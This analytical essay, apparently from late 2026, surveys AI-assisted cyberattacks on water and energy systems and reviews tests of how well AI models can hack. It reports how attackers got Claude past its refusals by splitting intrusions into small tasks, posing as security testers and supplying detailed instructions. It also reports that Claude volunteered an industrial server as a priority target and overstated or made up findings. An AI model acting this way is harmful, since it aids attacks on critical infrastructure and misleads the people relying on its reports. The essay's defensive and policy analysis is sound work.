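Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers wanted information and did not try to disrupt operations.

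The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. The deception worked long enough to start the campaign, but the volume of activity eventually led to their detection.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

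Claude also made mistakes, often overstating what it had found and sometimes making things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This applied to the models of September 2025, and later ones may be more reliable.

The 80 to 90 percent figure measures how the hackers divided the work between themselves and Claude, not uplift. A well-funded state group could presumably have carried out the same intrusions with its own staff, though more slowly or against fewer targets at once. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to attack on this scale. That may be right, but this campaign is poor evidence for it, because professionals ran it and built the system that directed Claude.

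Because the hackers reviewed each important step, a campaign like this would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, however much damage it did.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published no technical indicators, the digital traces that let other organizations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason, and that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity. Anthropic also did not name the victims or explain how it had linked the hackers to the Chinese state. Outsiders therefore could not verify the number of targets, the share of the work done by AI, or the attribution.

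Anthropic had a commercial interest in the disclosure, since it used it to recommend AI for cyber defense. But the disclosure also showed that Anthropic's safeguards had failed against a foreign government. The Mexican case later made the technical part of the account more believable, because Check Point found a similar setup there and investigators had the hacker's own files. That case did not help confirm that the first group was Chinese.

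Anthropic blamed the hackers, saying they had "manipulated" Claude. It banned their accounts over about ten days, notified the authorities and affected organizations, and improved its detection of misuse for hacking. It also argued that it should keep releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities.

Some politicians treated the campaign as a reason to regulate AI. Senator Chris Murphy wrote on social media that regulation had to become a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people were using dubious studies to scare the public and bring about regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and Anthropic's Logan Graham appeared at a hearing in December.

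By most of the tests, the disclosure did not trigger state law. SB 53 was already law, and the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed a month after the disclosure, became weaker.

### The Monterrey water utility

Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the Mexican campaign because the hacker had left evidence publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the theft of 150 gigabytes of government data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit counted nine compromised government bodies, but the tax authority and the national electoral institute said they had found no sign of a breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that one had occurred.

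One of the nine was Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, which provides water and drainage to about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine that intrusion.

Dragos analyzed more than 350 files and other artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. According to *AI in the Breach*, its report, Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion, wrote the hacking tools and revised them when they failed. The GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured text in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote had 17,000 lines of code, and Dragos estimated that AI had reduced days or weeks of development to hours.

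The hacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running software that connects industrial equipment to office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the hacker hadn't asked Claude to look for operational technology (OT), but Claude identified the server as part of critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Claude then looked up the manufacturer's documentation and ran two rounds of automated password guessing. Both failed, and the hacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

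### What the model added

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* concludes that the hacker lacked meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI provided it. Far more hackers know office systems than industrial ones. Without the AI, someone collecting identity records might not have noticed the industrial server or understood what it was for. If models routinely point out such servers, many ordinary data thieves could end up attacking OT.

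But Claude supplied only the first part of what an attacker would need. In Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, the attackers' hardest work had been learning to manipulate a particular site's equipment. The Monterrey intrusion ended before that stage, so it gives no evidence of whether Claude could have helped with it. In May 2026, before the summer attacks on American water systems, Dragos reported that current models offered no new OT-specific capabilities and that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

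The utility's weak security also made the attempt possible. Someone on its office network could reach the login page of the industrial software, which was protected by only a single password. If the utility had separated its office and industrial networks more strictly, Claude would have found much less. The password was a basic precaution, but it stopped the AI-assisted attempt. Claude used publicly known techniques, and a competent hacker could have tried the same thing by hand. The hacker behind the campaign also broke into several other victims manually, Gambit told Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

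Dragos, which sells software for monitoring industrial networks, used the case to argue that companies need monitoring as well as prevention. The argument is reasonable, since faster intruders leave less time to respond, but the failed login is better evidence for prevention than for monitoring.

The evidence of uplift in this case is unusually good because investigators could read both what the hacker asked for and what the model contributed unprompted. They had those records only because the hacker was careless. A similar intrusion by someone who used an open-weight model and secured their server might look like fast but ordinary hacking.

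### Who took the blame in Mexico

The hacker claimed to be looking for flaws under a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report them, but Claude at first objected to instructions to hide the activity. The hacker got past the refusals by giving Claude a detailed set of instructions instead of arguing. Anthropic told Bloomberg that Claude still refused some requests after that. The company banned the accounts and said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

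OpenAI also banned the hacker's accounts, but said its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules. Gambit and Dragos both describe GPT models doing substantial work, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement. One possible explanation is that the models refused openly malicious requests but accepted ones that looked harmless out of context, such as summarizing data.

The bans may not have ended the activity, because a hacker who loses one account may be able to open another. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses the Mexican campaign alongside attacks in June 2026 whose perpetrators also used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1.

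Headlines in the general and trade press put Claude's name first. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) added the case to an international database of AI incidents. Security specialists, however, mostly advised potential victims. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water industry's information-sharing center, urged utilities to prioritize early detection and response, and made no recommendations to Anthropic or OpenAI. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer needed specialized OT knowledge. The article presents the case as a sign that utilities have not properly secured their OT against such attackers.

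Mexico's federal government was still strengthening its own digital defenses in December 2026, according to Periódico Zócalo's *México enfrenta récord de ciberataques y brecha tecnológica*. The newspaper says the government was responding to millions of intrusion attempts, so the Monterrey case was at most a small part of the reason.

SB 53 had just taken effect, but the case fell far short of its thresholds because nobody was hurt and the known damage was stolen data.

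### The attack on Poland's energy system

On December 29, 2025, during snow and freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because the hackers wanted only to destroy.

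At the wind and solar farms, the hackers disabled the devices that grid companies use for remote monitoring and control, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 would not have destabilized the national grid, though the hackers had enough access to interrupt production. At the large heating plant, where someone had been exploring the network months earlier, security software stopped the data-wiping malware after it had started on more than 100 machines.

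A second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, came closer to an outage. The hackers locked staff out of the industrial controllers and stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers kept their heat. The plant first blamed the failure on an error by contractors who were working there that day. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened, and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* first disclosed the attack publicly in August 2026.

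The hackers relied heavily on poor security. The wind and solar farms allowed remote access without a second login factor, and many devices still had default passwords. The hackers reached the second heating plant through a private mobile data network that its users trusted but that let unrelated sites connect to each other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route. Finding it took persistence and some ingenuity, with or without help from a model.

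The only known trace of AI comes from the attack on the manufacturer, which was not an energy company. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the data-wiping script the hackers used there. One part of the script had a different style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments. It also used a method that looked faster than overwriting whole files but was slower. Russian hackers had been writing destructive malware for years, so the language model probably gave them negligible help.

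AI may have played a larger part that nobody could detect. The hackers erased logs and reset devices along their route, and any conversations with a model would have been on their own computers or a provider's servers. The automated steps at some sites are weak evidence of AI use, since the hackers who cut Kyiv's power in 2016 also automated their attack. CERT Polska did not identify the model behind the script and found the code too generic to help identify the attackers.

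### Russia, passwords and the missing AI company

Investigators disagreed at first about which Russian hackers were responsible. ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to one group, The Hacker News (2026) reported. CERT Polska matched the servers and routers used in the attack to a different group, which analysts link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The attack was formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

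Poland's prime minister confirmed the attack in January and said the country had stopped it, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. A senior minister said it had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings support fears of a heating loss more than fears of a blackout, though losing heat could have been just as dangerous in that weather.

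American agencies told energy companies to change default passwords immediately and to require equipment suppliers and installers to enforce such changes in future, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. CERT Polska also asked companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record notes that this goes well beyond the European Union's reporting rules. The second heating plant had no duty to treat its stopped turbine as a cyberattack. It told CERT Polska about the failure only for information, and the investigation began because the timing looked suspicious.

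## July to September 2026: the attacks on American water systems

In late July 2026, hackers interfered with the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Within about ten days, utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, and some had lost water pressure or told residents to boil their water. On August 19, federal agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking industrial controllers. The agencies did not connect the scripts to the July disruptions in that warning, though some news outlets treated them as part of the same campaign.

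### The warnings and the first attacks

CISA had warned on April 7 that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Rockwell Automation that were exposed to the internet. An update on July 22 added controllers from Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other manufacturers, according to Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*. Joe Slowik of the security company Dataminr found the update worrying because it also described hackers manipulating industrial processes and weakening safety.

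The Minnesota attacks began four days later, on Sunday, July 26, and continued on Monday. Local media reported notices from four cities, and on Tuesday the state's IT agency announced a "coordinated cyberattack" on more than 30 community water systems. Most of the confirmed attacks involved technology used to monitor and control equipment remotely, according to the Associated Press's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026).

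On July 30, the FBI and the EPA announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. Two days later, Michigan reported attacks on nine water systems, though an official said all nine were operating safely (Associated Press, 2026, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*). By about August 4, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Later in August, CISA said over 100 internet-exposed water systems had been targeted in July (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*).

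Minnesota's figure counts a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, even if residents noticed nothing, while CISA's figure counts systems that hackers had targeted. Probably far fewer than 100 towns, therefore, had trouble with their water. But CIRCIA did not require utilities to report the attacks to CISA, so the agency may have missed some.

Coker (2026) writes in *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water* that the FBI had received reports from 27 providers. This figure looks like a mistake. The FBI's alert gives no number of providers, but it gives July 27 as the starting date, which may be where the 27 came from.

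### What the hackers did to the water supply

The hackers reached controllers directly over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor the connected equipment and in some cases could not control it. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also reports that at least one organization found altered controller programs after noticing discrepancies at several sites. Altered programs are potentially more dangerous than a lockout because they can make equipment behave differently after staff regain access. The agencies advised utilities to check their backups for malicious changes before restoring them.

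The harm depended on what each controller did. Losing one that only measured a tank's water level was an inconvenience, while losing one that ran a pump could interrupt the supply unless staff could run the pump by hand. The FBI and EPA had received reports of flooding and loss of pressure, which is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. None of these alerts mentions any illness.

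Braham, a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis, had one of the best-documented disruptions. On a Monday morning, a water operator found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Hackers had shut down the controls for the well and the plant, so for a time the city had only the water in its tower. It asked residents to use as little as possible. According to the mayor's account in Noyes (2026), *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*, crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes. The city found no problem with water quality.

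Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, lost communication with its water equipment until Tuesday afternoon. Crews kept the system running, and the outage did not affect water levels or quality. CISA said the hackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes and advised even those with mature security programs to check their connections.

The 2023 attack on Aliquippa had also involved an exposed controller and a quick switch to manual operation. The main difference in 2026 was that many water systems had to make the switch at once. Each disruption was small, and local crews could usually handle it, but a utility that depends on outside technicians might have to wait if dozens of others need them the same day.

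### The AI-generated scripts

Neither of the July 30 alerts mentions AI. The first official account that summer of AI in attacks on this kind of equipment was *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A, 2026), which NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on August 19. The agencies wrote that hackers were using AI to generate scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts could read and change the controllers' memory and programs, and they looked like legitimate monitoring tools. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The targets included controllers designed for safety systems, the kind of equipment that the Triton hackers attacked in Saudi Arabia.

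The agencies judged that the hackers were probably still preparing for later disruption by studying their targets and testing scripts against particular models. The list of techniques includes changing data in a controller's memory as well as reading it, so the hackers were doing more than observing. But the agencies did not report that the scripts had stopped a pump or interrupted a service.

There are good reasons to treat these scripts as separate from the July attacks unless better evidence appears. The FBI said on July 30 that it had seen the lockouts only on two series of Rockwell controllers, but the August advisory is about Siemens equipment. The July hackers caused disruption openly, while the people using the scripts tried to pass them off as ordinary maintenance software. The August advisory does not mention Minnesota, Iran or the July disruptions, or attribute the scripts to anyone.

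The same group could still have done both, since it could easily have locked up Rockwell controllers in July while preparing a different operation against Siemens controllers. The agencies described the Siemens activity as "one subset of the wider threat landscape" and said hackers were also targeting other brands. The July 22 update had named Siemens among the manufacturers whose controllers Iran-linked hackers were attacking. A single group is only a possibility so far, and confirming it would not show whether AI helped with the first operation.

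Reporters made the connection look closer than it was. Greig wrote that the advisory appeared to expand the campaign beyond water utilities. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, wrote that the scripts targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. PLCs in general had played that role, but the lockouts the FBI had seen involved PLCs from a different manufacturer. Someone who read only Sabin's headline could easily conclude that AI had shut down the pump in Braham.

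The agencies did not name the AI model either, or say whether it ran on a provider's servers or was an open-weight model on the hackers' own computers. They did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Intelligence agencies often have reasons to keep such details secret, but without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider's safeguards failed or whether any provider could have seen the requests. In the Monterrey case, by contrast, investigators had the hacker's conversations with Claude and could identify both companies involved.

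### How much AI could have helped

Five US government agencies, including the NSA, wrote in the advisory that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial equipment. This is a strong claim, but the advisory gives no measurements, such as how long the scripts took to write or how skilled the hackers were.

Outside specialists mostly agreed with the agencies. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that hackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals before they could attack them. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, which tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that AI had shortened the path from a published flaw to a working script for people who could not have written one themselves. He called the reconnaissance "the first half of an effects operation" and said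 the second half took little effort once the first was done. Both men work for companies that benefit from concern about such attacks, but Mueller's point about manuals fits what happened in Monterrey, where Claude looked up the manufacturer's documentation.

The difficult part of the job was smaller than it had been for earlier attackers. The Triton hackers had to work out an unpublished protocol, while the hackers in the Siemens case used public information, known flaws and a freely available software library that already handled communication with the controllers. Some of the devices had default settings that barely restricted access. AI presumably saved the hackers time in combining these, but much of what they needed was already public. Proctor's "second half" may also be harder than he suggests, since changing a value in a controller is easy compared with knowing which change will damage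 a particular plant.

The hackers needed even less help for the July attacks. Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, called the method "almost primitive" in *Seven States, One Weak Spot*. Changing a password and a network address requires little knowledge of water treatment.

The number of targets is somewhat better evidence that the attackers used AI, since attacking over 100 systems in a month takes a lot of work, but an ordinary script can repeat the same few steps at hundreds of addresses. The FBI and EPA also offered an explanation that does not involve AI. Several victims had similar network setups provided by outside companies, so a method that worked on one customer could work on others.

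### The British power plant

On August 22 the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, leading to a four-day shutdown at about the time the American attacks began. It said the attack did not affect Britain's wider power supply. If the report is accurate, this attack stopped a physical operation for much longer than the one in Braham did.

The public evidence is limited. Sabin relied on the Telegraph for the basic facts, Coker also described the shutdown as reported rather than confirmed, and neither named the plant. Mueller told Sabin that key details were still unknown, including the type of plant and which devices the hackers had reached. He had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks, but without those details it is hard for outsiders to judge his reasons.

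It is also unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant themselves or whether its staff shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial's staff did. A precautionary shutdown would be weaker evidence that the hackers could control industrial equipment. Neither article gives evidence that AI was involved in the British attack.

The British government proposed its amendment on AI cybersecurity incidents two months after the report. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the government was already proposing other additions to the same bill in August.

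### Iran, Minnesota and the federal cuts

Most officials and specialists who named a suspect said it was Iran, which was at war with the United States that year. The FBI declined to identify anyone publicly in the first days. Minnesota's IT agency said the timing, methods and targets resembled those of incidents federal agencies had seen elsewhere, but it had not established that one group was responsible for all the attacks in the state. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told the Associated Press that researchers should "treat it like it's Iran until proven otherwise." She cited Iran's motives and its record of attacking water systems.

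That is a reasonable working assumption for people defending a utility, who lose little if it is wrong, but a weaker basis for retaliation or sanctions. Noyes, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, cites press reports that unnamed officials considered Iran-backed groups the likely culprits. The officials cautioned that their findings were preliminary and that someone might be impersonating Iran to raise tensions.

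*The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that even if the hackers were Iranian, it was unclear and possibly unlikely that Iran's leaders had ordered the attacks. The war had damaged Iran's communications and killed senior leaders, and the government had decentralized its operations in response. Mid-ranking operators or one faction might have acted on their own. This would make the attacks harder to deter, because the people the United States could threaten might not control the hackers.

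President Trump rejected the explanation that Iran was responsible. At a Cabinet meeting on July 31 he said, "I blame it on Minnesota because they're grossly incompetent," according to ABC News' *Trump blames Minnesota governor, not Iran, for cyberattacks* (2026). The governor, Tim Walz, is a Democrat. Incompetence in Minnesota might explain why controllers there were easy to reach, but not who attacked them or why utilities in other states had the same problem, which the FBI had announced the day before.

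Walz replied that Trump knew exactly who was responsible and had no plan to win the war with Iran. He also blamed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting project, which he said "took an axe to CISA." Noyes writes that the administration had cut about a third of CISA's staff. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that cuts to cybersecurity resources and uncertainty over federal grants left communities more vulnerable.

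The cuts probably hurt CISA's ability to help utilities more than its ability to warn them. CISA had issued its first warning more than three months before the attacks and updated it four days before they began. A small utility also needs someone to find its exposed controllers and disconnect them without interrupting the water supply. CISA's regional staff can help with this, so the cuts could plausibly have left more controllers online. But nobody has shown that any utility asked for help and didn't get it because of the cuts, and many controllers had been exposed for years before DOGE existed.

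### Exposed controllers and the companies that installed them

Security specialists and the federal agencies mostly focused on the exposed controllers. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security supplier to the government, told MeriTalk that direct internet access to controllers could quickly turn a cyber risk into a public health risk. Federal advice was much the same as after Aliquippa.

Some utilities may not have known that their controllers were online. CISA noted that the hackers had found controllers through cellular modems installed, sometimes without documentation, by utilities, vendors or system integrators (the contractors who assemble and connect industrial equipment). The Siemens advisory also warned that owners who gave integrators remote access might not realize that their systems were exposed.

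A utility can't disconnect a modem it doesn't know about. A security rule that covers only utilities would make them search for these connections, but it would not directly stop an integrator from setting up the next customer the same way. One careless integrator may create dozens of victims, so a duty on integrators could be cheaper to enforce than one on every small town.

AI companies received little blame. Greig and Sabin both covered the Siemens advisory and quoted several specialists on how AI helps attackers, but neither quoted anyone who held an AI company responsible. No model had been named, so critics had no particular company to accuse. The specialists also tended to say that AI made existing weaknesses easier to exploit. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gave attackers more speed and reach but did not remove old problems such as exposed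 equipment and systems that are hard to update.

California's SB 53 would not have changed this. The known damage was far below the law's thresholds. Also, a person who runs a script that a model wrote earlier is carrying out the attack personally, and the model may not be running at the time.

### Project Watershed 250 and help from AI companies

On August 31, five weeks after the first Minnesota attacks, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that gives Texas water and wastewater utilities free cybersecurity and AI tools. The EPA and CISA are the federal partners, and the state's Texas Cyber Command oversees the work. Pipeline companies, by contrast, were under a federal order three weeks after the Colonial shutdown.

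The companies provide services to find weaknesses and strengthen defenses. *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 participants. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division AWS and the startup Reflection AI develop or sell AI models. The others, such as Dragos, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, are mainly security, network or engineering companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the Monterrey hacker used, are not on the list.

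The project began before the July attacks. Sabin cites press reports that the White House had been developing it for months, along with similar programs for other industries. The attacks may have helped it attract attention and participants, much as the Colonial shortage publicized an executive order that officials had already drafted.

The pilot could still be useful, especially for small utilities without security staff. A town might need outside help to find an undocumented modem, for example. However, fixing the problems the companies find may cost money after the free services end, and the companies have a commercial reason to introduce their products to thousands of potential customers. Cairncross said that lessons from Texas would inform a possible expansion to other states. The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027 and was only half finished in early December.

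Taking part in Project Watershed 250 is also much easier for an AI company than accepting a duty to prevent misuse. A company that gives a Texas utility free software does not have to test how useful its models are to hackers or report what its users do with them. A company could both help utilities and accept such a duty, but the project calls only for the help.

### Calls for binding rules

*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that by August 20, support was growing for stricter oversight of utilities and more money for them. Supporters wanted minimum security standards and better intelligence sharing. Measures introduced in response to the attacks included water-security legislation in the Senate and a watch center for utilities, according to Greig. Federal officials had long known about the problem. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), senior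 officials worried about poorly protected civilian water supplies, as well as Guam's military bases, after a late 2022 hack of a water system there that intelligence agencies attributed to China.

Noyes made one of the more specific proposals, which was for Congress to require every water system above a modest size to be able to run manually for 72 hours and to prove it in a yearly drill. He called this a time standard rather than a technology mandate. It would address one of the things that determined how badly the July attacks hurt each utility, though it would not keep hackers out. After Colonial, Senator Johnson had objected that security standards would go out of date when hackers changed their methods, a problem this standard would avoid.

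The proposal has drawbacks. Running a system by hand takes trained people, and the smallest utilities have the fewest. A rule limited to systems above a modest size might exempt places like Braham. And 72 hours of manual operation would do little about altered controller programs if staff didn't notice them before switching the automatic controls back on.

Noyes writes that the EPA has no authority to impose binding cyber standards on water utilities. The agency took the opposite view in a 2023 memorandum, but withdrew it before a court decided the matter. A new law would settle the question. Without one, the EPA would probably face the same lawsuit if it tried to impose standards.

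He also wanted Congress to make a cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments permanent and reserve a sizable share of the money for water systems. The program had lapsed once and was running on one-year extensions. He suggested that governors could meanwhile use their existing authority to put National Guard cyber teams on standby and arrange for states to help each other, as power companies do after hurricanes.

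The table lists the main responses and proposals.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Federal alerts of July 30 and August 19 | Nobody | Utilities and other owners of controllers, with advice |
| CISA's guidance on internet exposure, late August | Nobody | Organizations with exposed equipment |
| Project Watershed 250, from August 31 | Nobody | Texas water utilities, with free services |
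| 72-hour manual operation (proposed by Noyes) | Water systems above a modest size | Their customers |
| Permanent cybersecurity grants (proposed by Noyes) | Nobody directly | State and local governments, including water utilities |
| National Guard teams and mutual aid (proposed by Noyes) | Nobody directly | Small utilities during an attack |

None of these would place a duty on AI developers. CISA's unfinished incident-reporting rule would apply to many utilities, but even a utility that reported everything it knew might be unable to say whether the hackers had used AI.

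## How likely a serious AI-assisted attack is, as of December 2026

An AI-assisted attack that interrupts one town's water for a few hours is now likely, and it may already have happened without anyone detecting that AI was used. An attack that leaves a region without power for weeks is much less likely, because it requires abilities that public tests have barely measured.

Attacks can be grouped into three levels of harm. The lowest is a local disruption of a few hours, like the one at Braham's water plant in July 2026. The middle level is a regional disruption of several days, like the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The highest is an attack that kills someone or stops a service for weeks. Ransomware attacks on hospitals have already reached this level without any known help from AI, but no publicly known cyberattack on a power grid or water system has.

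To cause physical harm, an attacker usually has to enter a network, reach the equipment, understand the physical process, disrupt it, and sustain the disruption despite the staff's efforts to run things by hand. Affecting a whole region may require repeating these steps at many sites. Based on public evidence, AI helps much more with the early steps than with the later ones.

### Entering the network

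The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network. On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy. Despite its name, this range imitates the office network of a fictional research company, not a power plant. It has strong security controls, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find.

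GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

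AISI cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and that some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's setup also gave the models an easier start than intended. On the other hand, the range had no forgotten old servers or employees to deceive, both of which are common in real networks. AISI thought that better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the results further.

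Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defense contractor, found larger differences between models when it tested 18 of them on office networks. Claude Mythos was the only one to take over the network without a stolen password, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But the ranking changed when the testers gave inexpensive attack software to Claude Sonnet 5, which had placed 15th. A model's weak score without such software is therefore not very reassuring.

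In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems by mistake during security tests. They mostly used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, many of them using software that lets a model run an intrusion by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that hackers reportedly used one such program to break into the European Commission in October.

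The best experiment on how much AI helps attackers is less alarming. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run a randomized trial with 157 people, half of whom had access to AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimated benefits of AI for completing a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience.

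The RAND and AISI results are compatible. RAND's trial used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and ended in January 2026, well before the Astra models. It also measured how much AI helped people, while AISI measured what a model could do alone. The two also differed in safeguards. Half of RAND's participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

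Hackers can avoid refusals by using open-weight models, which are somewhat less capable. AISI found that the best one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in early and mid-2025. If the gap stays about the same, anyone could download a model with the Astra models' hacking ability by around the middle of 2027.

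AI therefore already gives attackers substantial help in breaking into office networks. This matters most for hospitals, where attackers may not need to go beyond those networks.

### Reaching the equipment

AISI also has an industrial test range, "Cooling Tower," which simulates a seven-step attack on a control system. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack. The Decoder reports that the model got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to handle the equipment.

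By May, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed the 32-step office attack in six of ten. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which describes both ranges, found that models did better the more computing power they could use during an attack, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker with more money could therefore get further with the same model.

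Booz Allen's tests on industrial equipment produced stronger results in October. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated laboratory. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment.

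This result is the clearest evidence that AI can get from the network to the machinery without a specialist's help. A few months earlier, in Monterrey, Claude had found the water utility's industrial server but could not get past its password. However, Booz Allen sells protection against AI attackers, and success in its own laboratory may not carry over to a plant with unusual equipment and staff who notice when machinery moves.

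Attackers can skip this stage when controllers are exposed to the internet. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) notes that the hackers whom American agencies link to Iran have been reaching controllers since at least March 2026 without exploiting any software flaw. AI adds little in such cases, except perhaps by finding more exposed equipment.

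### Understanding the physical process

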